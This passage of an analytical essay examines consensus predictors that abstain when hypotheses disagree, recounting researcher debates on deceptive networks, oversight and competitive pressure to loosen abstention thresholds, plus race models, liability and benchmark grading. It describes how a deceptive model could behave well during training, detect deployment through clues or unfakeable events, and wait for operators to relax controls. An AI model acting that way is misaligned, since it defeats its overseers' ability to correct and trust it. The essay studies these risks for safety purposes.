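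Demski's largest estimate is for an exact copy of a person. A brain has at least 100 neurons, and if each has at least ten meaningfully different configurations, there are at least 10¹⁰⁰ possible brains to consider. Cohen replied that nobody should train 10¹⁰⁰ networks, and that doing so wouldn't help much anyway. The estimate also includes every possible brain before any data come in, but the rule only has to run the hypotheses that remain plausible afterward, and it is unknown how many would remain.

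Another reason to keep many hypotheses is that a benign one can be dropped through bad luck. Demski imagined a program learning to imitate a woman called Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter and much else. No realistic hypothesis gets all her opinions right from the start. A benign hypothesis might guess right only about flowers, while a malign one guesses right about butter. If butter suddenly becomes a large part of Sally's life, the malign hypothesis could push the benign one out of the top set.

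Cohen answered that malign hypotheses shouldn't be luckier than benign ones. For every malign hypothesis that is right about butter, there should be a benign one that is also right. This is reasonable if the program considers every plausible hypothesis, but Cohen acknowledged that a more efficient search might miss the benign one.

### Keeping the runners-up

Cohen's main reply to concerns about computation was that the vast majority of the work is training, the search for a good hypothesis. The program already has to consider many hypotheses to find the best one, and the consensus rule only requires it to keep the runners-up. Both kinds of predictor can also save computation in the same ways, such as by updating their weights only occasionally.

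Demski agreed that this was fair for an idealized search, which compares hypotheses explicitly. Deep learning instead starts with one network and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its errors, a procedure called gradient descent, so it doesn't produce a list of other strong hypotheses. Saving earlier versions of the network would not provide one, because they would be too similar to the final version, their extra mistakes would cause pointless abstentions, and they might contain the beginnings of the same malign structure. Demski therefore thought the rule would need separate training runs, which multiply the cost of both training and use.

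The table gives an invented example in which training a network costs £1 billion and using it over its lifetime costs £100 million.

| Hypotheses consulted | One search that keeps the runners-up | Separate training run for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.1 billion | £1.1 billion |
| 10 | £2 billion | £11 billion |
| 100 | £11 billion | £110 billion |

If a search could find the runners-up without extra compute, consulting ten hypotheses would less than double the total compute. Consulting 100 would multiply it by ten, because using the predictor would then take much more compute than training it. A more heavily used predictor would reach that tenfold increase with fewer hypotheses.

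Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had raised the same difficulty in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Gradient descent is a local search, meaning it moves by small steps from its current position. In Hubinger's view, it finds only the well-performing model that is easiest to reach. If that model is deceptive, it is "cold comfort" that a correct one exists elsewhere.

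Kosoy suggested starting the search from different random points or adding noise to it, which might produce something like the top few hypotheses. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, probably more so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik worried that a group of networks would share errors, but he would still feel safer relying on the group than on one network. Cohen accepted that the errors might be correlated and claimed only a theoretical solution, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

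Cohen was more confident that any generally intelligent system would have to produce varied hypotheses. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence has to think of both meanings before asking which one the speaker intended. A scientist needs competing explanations to design an experiment. Cohen doubted that a program could do human-level science if it stopped at the first model it found.

Hubinger answered that gradient descent doesn't have to do science itself because it can find a network that does, just as evolution produced people without being an intelligent predictor.

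Both could be right, because a single network might evaluate several hypotheses internally even if the training method that produced it never lists or weighs them. Cohen described the remaining problem as extracting diverse models from a neural network and thought it might be tractable. Demski knew people who had spent much more than ten hours on the consensus rule before concluding that it was a dead end.

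A consensus predictor needs some extra compute to run, because it can't detect disagreement by running only one hypothesis. Current methods also need separate training runs, though a way to extract hypotheses from one network would remove that need. But if ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, better training won't help any method that runs the hypotheses one by one.

### A predictor that uses what the malign one knows

Kosoy argued that a cautious predictor need not know less than a reckless one. Her argument has four steps.

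1. If a capable prediction algorithm makes a malign prediction, the knowledge that the prediction is malign exists somewhere inside it. So does the knowledge that several plausible hypotheses fit the data.
2. An equally capable algorithm must therefore exist that uses this knowledge to abstain in ambiguous cases.
3. The abstaining algorithm can be general-purpose. It doesn't need to be built around the details of our world.
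4. A training method powerful enough to produce superintelligence can probably find this algorithm, and can do so using only artificial data.

For the last step, she proposed training a predictor in a large number of randomly generated worlds, where the true probabilities are available. Abstaining earns nothing. A prediction earns

reward = 1 − (1 − a) × the largest value of (p + b)/(q + b),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, and a and b are constants between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a 50% chance to an impossible outcome earns 1 − 0.9 × 51 = −44.9, which cancels out 449 perfect predictions. A predictor that maximized this reward would risk that mistake only if it was about 99.8% sure of being right. Kosoy thought the details of the formula probably needed work.

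#### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger called the argument "very sketchy" and rejected its first step, arguing that gradient descent and evolution don't understand anything and so can't know that a model they have found is malign. Kosoy replied that the model is part of the algorithm's state, and that if evolution produces a mind that deliberately makes a false prediction, that mind knows the prediction is false. In Kosoy's view, the abstaining algorithm could form beliefs the same way and add a confidence threshold.

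Hubinger then argued that this algorithm might be much harder to find. A deceptive network might contain only a general instruction to think of good strategies for some goal. It would then work out its deception while running, leaving no ready-made part to copy. Kosoy answered that the same general instruction could serve the abstaining predictor if its goal were to maximize her reward.

Hubinger thought the difficulty lay in the goal. Two networks could plan in the same way and differ only in their goals. The honest one needs the right goal to do well in training, while the deceptive one can have almost any goal, because it will behave well until it has a chance to pursue it. If the right goal takes 500 bits to describe and the simplest goal takes 20, the honest network takes 480 more bits to describe, and local search is more likely to find the deceptive one.

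Kosoy replied that her reward is not complicated. She added that a deceptive network has to detect when training is over, and it can't distinguish its training worlds from the real world if both come from the same distribution. Testing it in n artificial worlds, each for as long as its intended use, could then reduce the chance of failure to roughly 1/n. A thousand such tests would be expensive but would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

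Hubinger thought a network good enough to compete would always be able to tell training from real use, because the real text it needed would reveal the year and contain other clues. It could also wait for an event that its trainers couldn't fake, such as someone factoring a number far too large for present computers. Hubinger also expected that artificial data alone wouldn't be enough to train a system that can accomplish things in the world, and that later training on real data would overwhelm any good habits it had learned. Kosoy replied that designers could build the useful regularities of our world into the artificial data, and that an unlimited supply of it might help a method that currently needs too much real data.

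Kosoy and Hubinger eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in assuming that the real world is like a draw from the artificial ones. Kosoy's proposal might work under this assumption, but Hubinger seriously doubted that the assumption would be useful in practice.

#### What the argument establishes

These objections mostly concern present training methods, and an abstaining predictor with the same knowledge could still exist. Christiano also questioned whether anyone could write one down. A malign hypothesis may need to consider only a few possibilities, such as its own world and the one it is attacking, while the predictor has to search broadly enough to include the truth. Kosoy hoped to prove that if a predictor finds one hypothesis, and that hypothesis has found another, the predictor also finds the second. She had no proof but didn't think the claim implausible.

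Her first step also applies only to hypotheses that mislead deliberately. An exception hypothesis may contain no information that its exception is wrong. A predictor built from the knowledge contained in malign hypotheses might miss such errors, and it might also abstain less often than a strict consensus predictor.

A single network trained to abstain would also lack the main safeguard of the consensus rule. Hubinger noted that this training doesn't guarantee that the true model has to approve every action.

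### Matching the knowledge of every hypothesis

Christiano preferred to make the system at least as well informed as any hypothesis it runs. Suppose beings in a simulated universe notice that some decisions matter more than others and simulate only the important ones. Their hypothesis then gains an advantage over a prior that ignores importance. A system that also noticed this could correct its own prior and remove the advantage. Christiano called such a system epistemically competitive with an attacker, and thought that a system that wasn't would be in trouble for other reasons.

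Christiano gives a fuller account in *Towards formalizing universality*. The aim is a question-answering system that "dominates" any computation simple enough for it to oversee. Suppose we learn that the system's estimate of the chance of harm is 2% and the computation's is 30%. If the system dominates the computation, we should expect the chance to be about 2%, because the system's estimate already takes into account all the useful information in the computation. If the computation proposes a computer with a hidden flaw that an attacker could use, the system's answers should take the flaw into account.

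The consensus rule would treat 2% and 30% as a disagreement and might abstain, while a dominating system could answer. The dominating system could also use much less computing power, because Christiano wants it to need only slightly more than the computation it oversees. If overseeing a hypothesis took three times as much computing power as running it, the total would be four times what the hypothesis needs alone, whatever ε/δ was.

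Nobody has built such a system. Christiano's candidates include debates between AI systems with a human judge, and large teams of people and AI helpers. Christiano thinks none of the practical versions is likely to work without further ideas. The hardest computations to dominate are those that work well for reasons nobody understands. For example, a search might find a program that forecasts the stock market through a strange calculation on a table of numbers. The overseer could tell from the program's record that its forecasts are good, but would also have to discover what all the other numbers in the table imply about the world.

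Christiano's system has a harder task than Kosoy's predictor because it must have enough information to settle an ambiguous case, not just detect that the case is ambiguous.

### When asking is better than guessing

When its hypotheses disagree about a decision, a consensus predictor asks for help, while a less cautious predictor with the same knowledge and running costs acts on its most probable hypothesis. Better training can make these disagreements rarer, but it can't remove this difference between the predictors unless the first stops requiring consensus.

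Asking the manager can still be better than guessing. Suppose a correct decision is worth £1,000, a wrong one costs £10,000, and the most probable hypothesis is right in 99% of disputed cases. Guessing is worth £890 on average. If the manager is always right, asking her is worth £1,000 minus the cost of her time and the delay, so the cautious predictor does better whenever that cost is below £110. If a wrong decision costs £1 million, that threshold rises to about £10,000.

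The result changes if the predictor is better than the person it asks. If the manager is right only 95% of the time, her answers are worth £450 on average, so guessing is worth more even if her time is free. A planner that has surpassed its demonstrator could likewise do worse whenever it asks her what to do.

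## Whether competition would loosen the threshold

Asking a person can be best for everyone a decision affects but bad for the company that runs the predictor. The company earns the revenue from a right answer, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a wrong one.

### When a developer prefers to answer

Suppose a developer gains v when its predictor gives a right answer. A wrong answer does harm L, and the developer bears a share s of it. An abstention is worth nothing to the developer. If the predictor is right with probability p, answering is worth pv − (1 − p)sL on average, which is above zero when

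p > sL / (v + sL).

The table assumes that L is 99 and that a right answer is worth 1 to society. Where rivalry raises v to 5, the extra 4 is business the developer takes from competitors. The last column gives society's average result from an answer exactly at the cut-off.

| Developer's situation | s | v | Cut-off | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
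| Bears all the harm, with rivalry | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | −4 |
| Bears a tenth of the harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | −8 |
| Bears a tenth of the harm, with rivalry | 0.1 | 5 | 0.66 | −33 |

The developer answers when the odds of being right are better than sL:v, so the effects of the two pressures multiply. Bearing only a tenth of the harm cuts the required odds by a factor of ten, and rivalry cuts them by a further factor of five, from 99:1 to about 2:1 overall. Abstaining may also harm the developer, for example by losing it a customer. If that harm is 1, the cut-off of 0.91 falls to 0.82.

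The cut-off is a probability and α is a limit on weights, but a simple case shows how they relate. Suppose two hypotheses make opposite predictions with certainty, and their weights are p and 1 − p. The one with less weight can block the answer only if its weight is at least α, so the predictor answers when p is greater than 1 − α. Cut-offs of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.66 then correspond to α values of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.34.

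A developer who sets α this way is treating a hypothesis's weight as its chance of being right, but a malign hypothesis could hold 90% of the weight and still be wrong about the reserve account. Cohen and colleagues instead derive α from the prior weight of the truth. In the reversed office example, a 99% guarantee needed an α of 0.0002, so an α of 0.09 would be 450 times too large.

A good record tempts operators to raise α, but a malign hypothesis that predicts correctly until it has a better chance to succeed would produce the same record. This is true even if the leading hypothesis has been right in 10,000 queries in a row, which by a standard calculation puts its error rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that every observation these hypotheses receive comes from a query, so they could soon infer that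 α is too small for them to succeed. They would then have to wait for the operators to raise it, perhaps under commercial pressure.

### A race between developers

A system that never waits for a person can act sooner than a closely supervised rival. High-frequency trading algorithms already act without waiting, although they choose from a narrow range of preset actions. If speed decides who wins, a developer may give up caution.

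Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

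Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth more to it than a rival's win by e times the safety level. In return, it accepts an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

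If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. The leader can be careful only up to the point where a reckless second team would overtake it. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
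| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

For a consensus predictor, the model's most important assumption is that safety always slows progress. If differences in skill matter much more than the delay from abstaining, μ is large and developers can be cautious without losing much chance of winning. With two teams, full enmity and no information, the risk disappears once μ reaches 2. The model therefore predicts that developers will loosen α only if abstaining slows them much. It also assumes that there is a single prize, each team chooses its safety level only once, and nobody enforces rules.

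According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), such a race could reduce spending on responsible development until even the winner barely benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study sharing the winner's gains as a possible remedy. Teams that share the gains mind a rival's success less, so sharing works like a reduction in enmity. In the table, halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 80% to 60% if the teams know nothing about capabilities, but only from 83% to 67% if they know everything.

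### Whether an unsafe predictor helps its owner

Self-interest may not be enough to make developers keep α small, even though a predictor that malign hypotheses can steer is no advantage to its owner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, but the teams in their model still take large risks, because a careful team may lose to a less careful one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that shared danger can lead firms to hold back, but only if the danger is large enough. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their capabilities while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

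Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The outcome then depends on the effective hazard, a single disaster rate that summarizes how dangerous racing is.

- **Below 0.5**, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
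- **Above 1**, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

So the reply holds when developers recognize that the danger is large, but a malign hypothesis that behaves well for years would make it look small. Even if everyone recognized the danger, competition might still loosen the threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival.

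Restraint is also harder when firms can hide what they are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. In much of the middle range, joint restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a long one lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can respond. A company could raise α by changing one number in its software, and rivals might not find out for a long time.

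This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take more risks when they know more. Those teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time and use it to punish a rival for speeding up.

### What benchmarks reward

Developers also compete on published tests. Most of these give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This makes L zero in the cut-off formula, so any guess with a chance of being right is worthwhile.

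*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations to see how common this kind of grading is, and concludes that it rewards "guessing or bluffing". Adam Kalai co-wrote the paper shortly before he and others proposed consensus sampling. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models may learn to bluff before they are tested.

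Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One model can reliably answer 650, abstains on the rest and scores 650. A second model can reliably answer only 600, but it guesses on the other 400 and gets about 100 of them right. It scores about 700 and ranks higher, even though it can reliably answer fewer questions.

A penalty for wrong answers would reverse this. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score 400 and the first would still score 650. In general, if a wrong answer loses k points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 gives a cut-off of 0.5, a penalty of 9 gives 0.9, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99. The penalty works only if the grader notices the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that many evaluations use a language model as the grader, and that these graders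 sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

One widely followed test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, does take off points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, launched it in November 2025. In September 2026, the firm's results page showed GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, its score of 43 means that it answered about 24% wrongly and refused about 9%, so it would have guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer. With a penalty nine times as large, the same answers would have scored about −149. Penalizing errors is therefore not enough to reward caution, because a knowledgeable model can still guess freely and score well if the penalty is small.

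The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, which it calls the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon.

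Carbon had just taken first place on the firm's overall index of ability, so a model can lead with a low rate of guessing. This counts against a simple version of the competitiveness objection. A model with a high rate can also rank near the top, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it placed second in November.

This evidence has limits. Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place, so its rank is weak evidence of what customers would choose. It also decides for itself when to refuse and doesn't need to satisfy a top set or have staff answer its queries, so it avoids most of the drawbacks of a consensus predictor. A low rate on its own is easy to achieve, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The lowest rate on the September page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

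### A method that stopped abstaining

Researchers have already removed abstention from consensus sampling, a method based on agreement. Reliable Consensus Sampling, the algorithm in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, returns a rejected output where the original method would have abstained.

This weakens the guarantee. The new bound on the risk of an unsafe output is

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (chance that every attempt fails) × (chance that the output returned afterward is unsafe).

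The first part is the original bound. The proof treats the second part as negligible, but the chance that every attempt fails equals the original method's abstention rate, which was over 70% in the researchers' experiments. At that rate, the second part is small only if the last step almost always picks a safe output.

The last step offers no such assurance. It takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, as many as there are supposedly safe models, and returns the one with the most support from the models that favor it most. If three of five models are safe and all three attempts have failed, all three outputs qualify for this step.

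| Rejected output | Probability under each safe model | Probability under each unsafe model | Chance of acceptance under the original rule | Support from its two strongest backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmless outputs, each | 0.2 | 0 | 56% | 0.4 |
| One harmful output | 0 | 0.9 | 0% | 1.8 |

The new method returns the harmful output, which the original method could never have accepted. When there are more attempts than safe models, a harmful output like this one would usually drop out before the last step, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

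The experiments recorded whether each output came from a safe or an unsafe model. The table gives the results as percentages of all runs.

| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: unsafe model | Original: abstained | New: safe model | New: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
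| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

In the first setting, the new method gives four times as many answers from safe models as the original, and raises their share of all answers from 72% to 83%. But it also more than doubles the number of answers from unsafe models. A user who cares about the quality of a typical answer would prefer the new method, while someone who fears a single terrible answer would prefer the original.

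If we count every answer from an unsafe model as harmful, the new method is better for society in the first setting only if the harm from a harmful answer is less than about seven times the benefit of a good one. A developer who bears a tenth of the harm would prefer the method until that ratio reached 67. If competition had also raised the developer's gain from a good answer to five times its value to society, the developer would prefer the method until the ratio reached about 340.

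The assumption is pessimistic about the original method, because an unsafe model can produce a harmless output and the original rule favors outputs that the other models might also have produced.

The researchers suggest two refinements. One removes models that someone later identifies as unsafe. It picked them out with about 90% accuracy, but it learns from a harmful output only after the system has delivered it. After the failed attempts, the other flips a coin to decide whether to abstain. A developer under pressure could increasingly weight that coin towards answering.

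This evidence is about researchers' priorities. Nobody has built a top set for a large language model, so there is no record of companies raising α. The nearest commercial case is Waymo, which promised to make its cars more decisive at dark traffic signals, but it was responding to blocked streets rather than to a rival.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law could raise s. In the first table, making the developer bear all the harm moves its cut-off from 0.66 to 0.95, even with rivalry unchanged. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth £10 billion causes £1 trillion of harm, it bears at most 1% of that harm. With s at 1%, the first cut-off in the table would be about 0.5 instead of 0.99. So liability is weakest for the largest disasters, which the consensus rule is meant to prevent.

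*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much liability might achieve in a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The companies hurry for two reasons. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, much like a low s, and each improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving early, much like a high v. The table shows the probability of catastrophe when Gan removes one or both of these forces, starting from a race with a 75% or a 25% risk.

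| Situation | Dangerous case | Less dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% | about 10% |
| One common rule sets the pace for all | 6% | 4% |

Liability helps a great deal in both cases. Removing the reward for speed helps much more than liability in the dangerous case and slightly less in the other. These results come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research.

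An experiment with people is less encouraging about liability. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

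Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. The difference from the 10% group was larger, so adding a penalty where there was almost none may matter more than increasing one that is already heavy.

The state of the race better predicted players' choices. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one in the next round nearly doubled, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and a company with lawyers and a board may respond to liability more carefully than someone playing a short game. Still, the patterns suggest that if one developer raised α, others could follow.

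### A threshold for everyone

A regulator could require every company to use the same α. A cautious company would then lose no customers to a less cautious one, at least among the companies the rule covers.

But α means little without the list of hypotheses. A company could adopt a very small α and then consider only a few nearly identical models, which would hardly ever disagree. Goel and colleagues found that when other models decided when a program should stop, near-copies of the program caught far fewer of the problems than models trained to differ from it. A better test might be to add an exception hypothesis of known weight to the list and check that the predictor abstains when that exception applies.

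Companies might also offset the rule by taking more risk elsewhere. In the dangerous version of Gan's scenario, raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% makes capability research more attractive, so the share spent on capability research rises from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on pace would lower it to 4%. Similarly, a company that has to keep α small could put its predictor in charge of many more decisions.

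A rule needs to bind everyone to have its full effect. If only one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only partly. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. An auditor could in principle inspect a predictor's threshold for abstaining. But the accord is voluntary, and it includes no penalties and no limit on the pace of development.

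### Strict thresholds only where errors are costly

Companies could use consensus predictors only for decisions where an error would do great harm. Competition between chatbots would then put no pressure on companies to loosen α for decisions about a power grid. A predictor that abstains only when harm is possible would lose fewer customers, which would further reduce the pressure to loosen α.

This works well when the harm from an error is large compared with the gain from a right answer. If the harm L is 9,900 and the gain v is 1, a developer who bears a tenth of the harm still has a cut-off of 0.999. If v also rises, to 100, the advantage disappears and the cut-off falls back to 0.91. This may happen with a large financial trade, since a bigger stake raises both the possible profit and the possible loss.

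Someone also has to recognize beforehand which decisions are high-stakes. A company might use an ordinary predictor to write routine software, and a malign hypothesis could plant a flaw in the software that later affects the power grid.

### Voluntary restraint

Companies sometimes accept a delay that no rule requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026 that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

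The delay shows that a leading company will give up some speed for safety, but it seems to have gained little time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

Keeping α small is also a more open-ended commitment than Anthropic's delay, which has a planned end. A consensus predictor puts the company at a disadvantage every time it abstains, for as long as the company uses it. The company may have to decide repeatedly not to raise α, including when its rivals are ahead.

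Anthropic was not behind when it announced the delay, since its Claude Fable 5.2 had ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index earlier that month. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants tended to take fewer risks when ahead, so a leader's restraint is weak evidence of what a company would do with α after falling behind.
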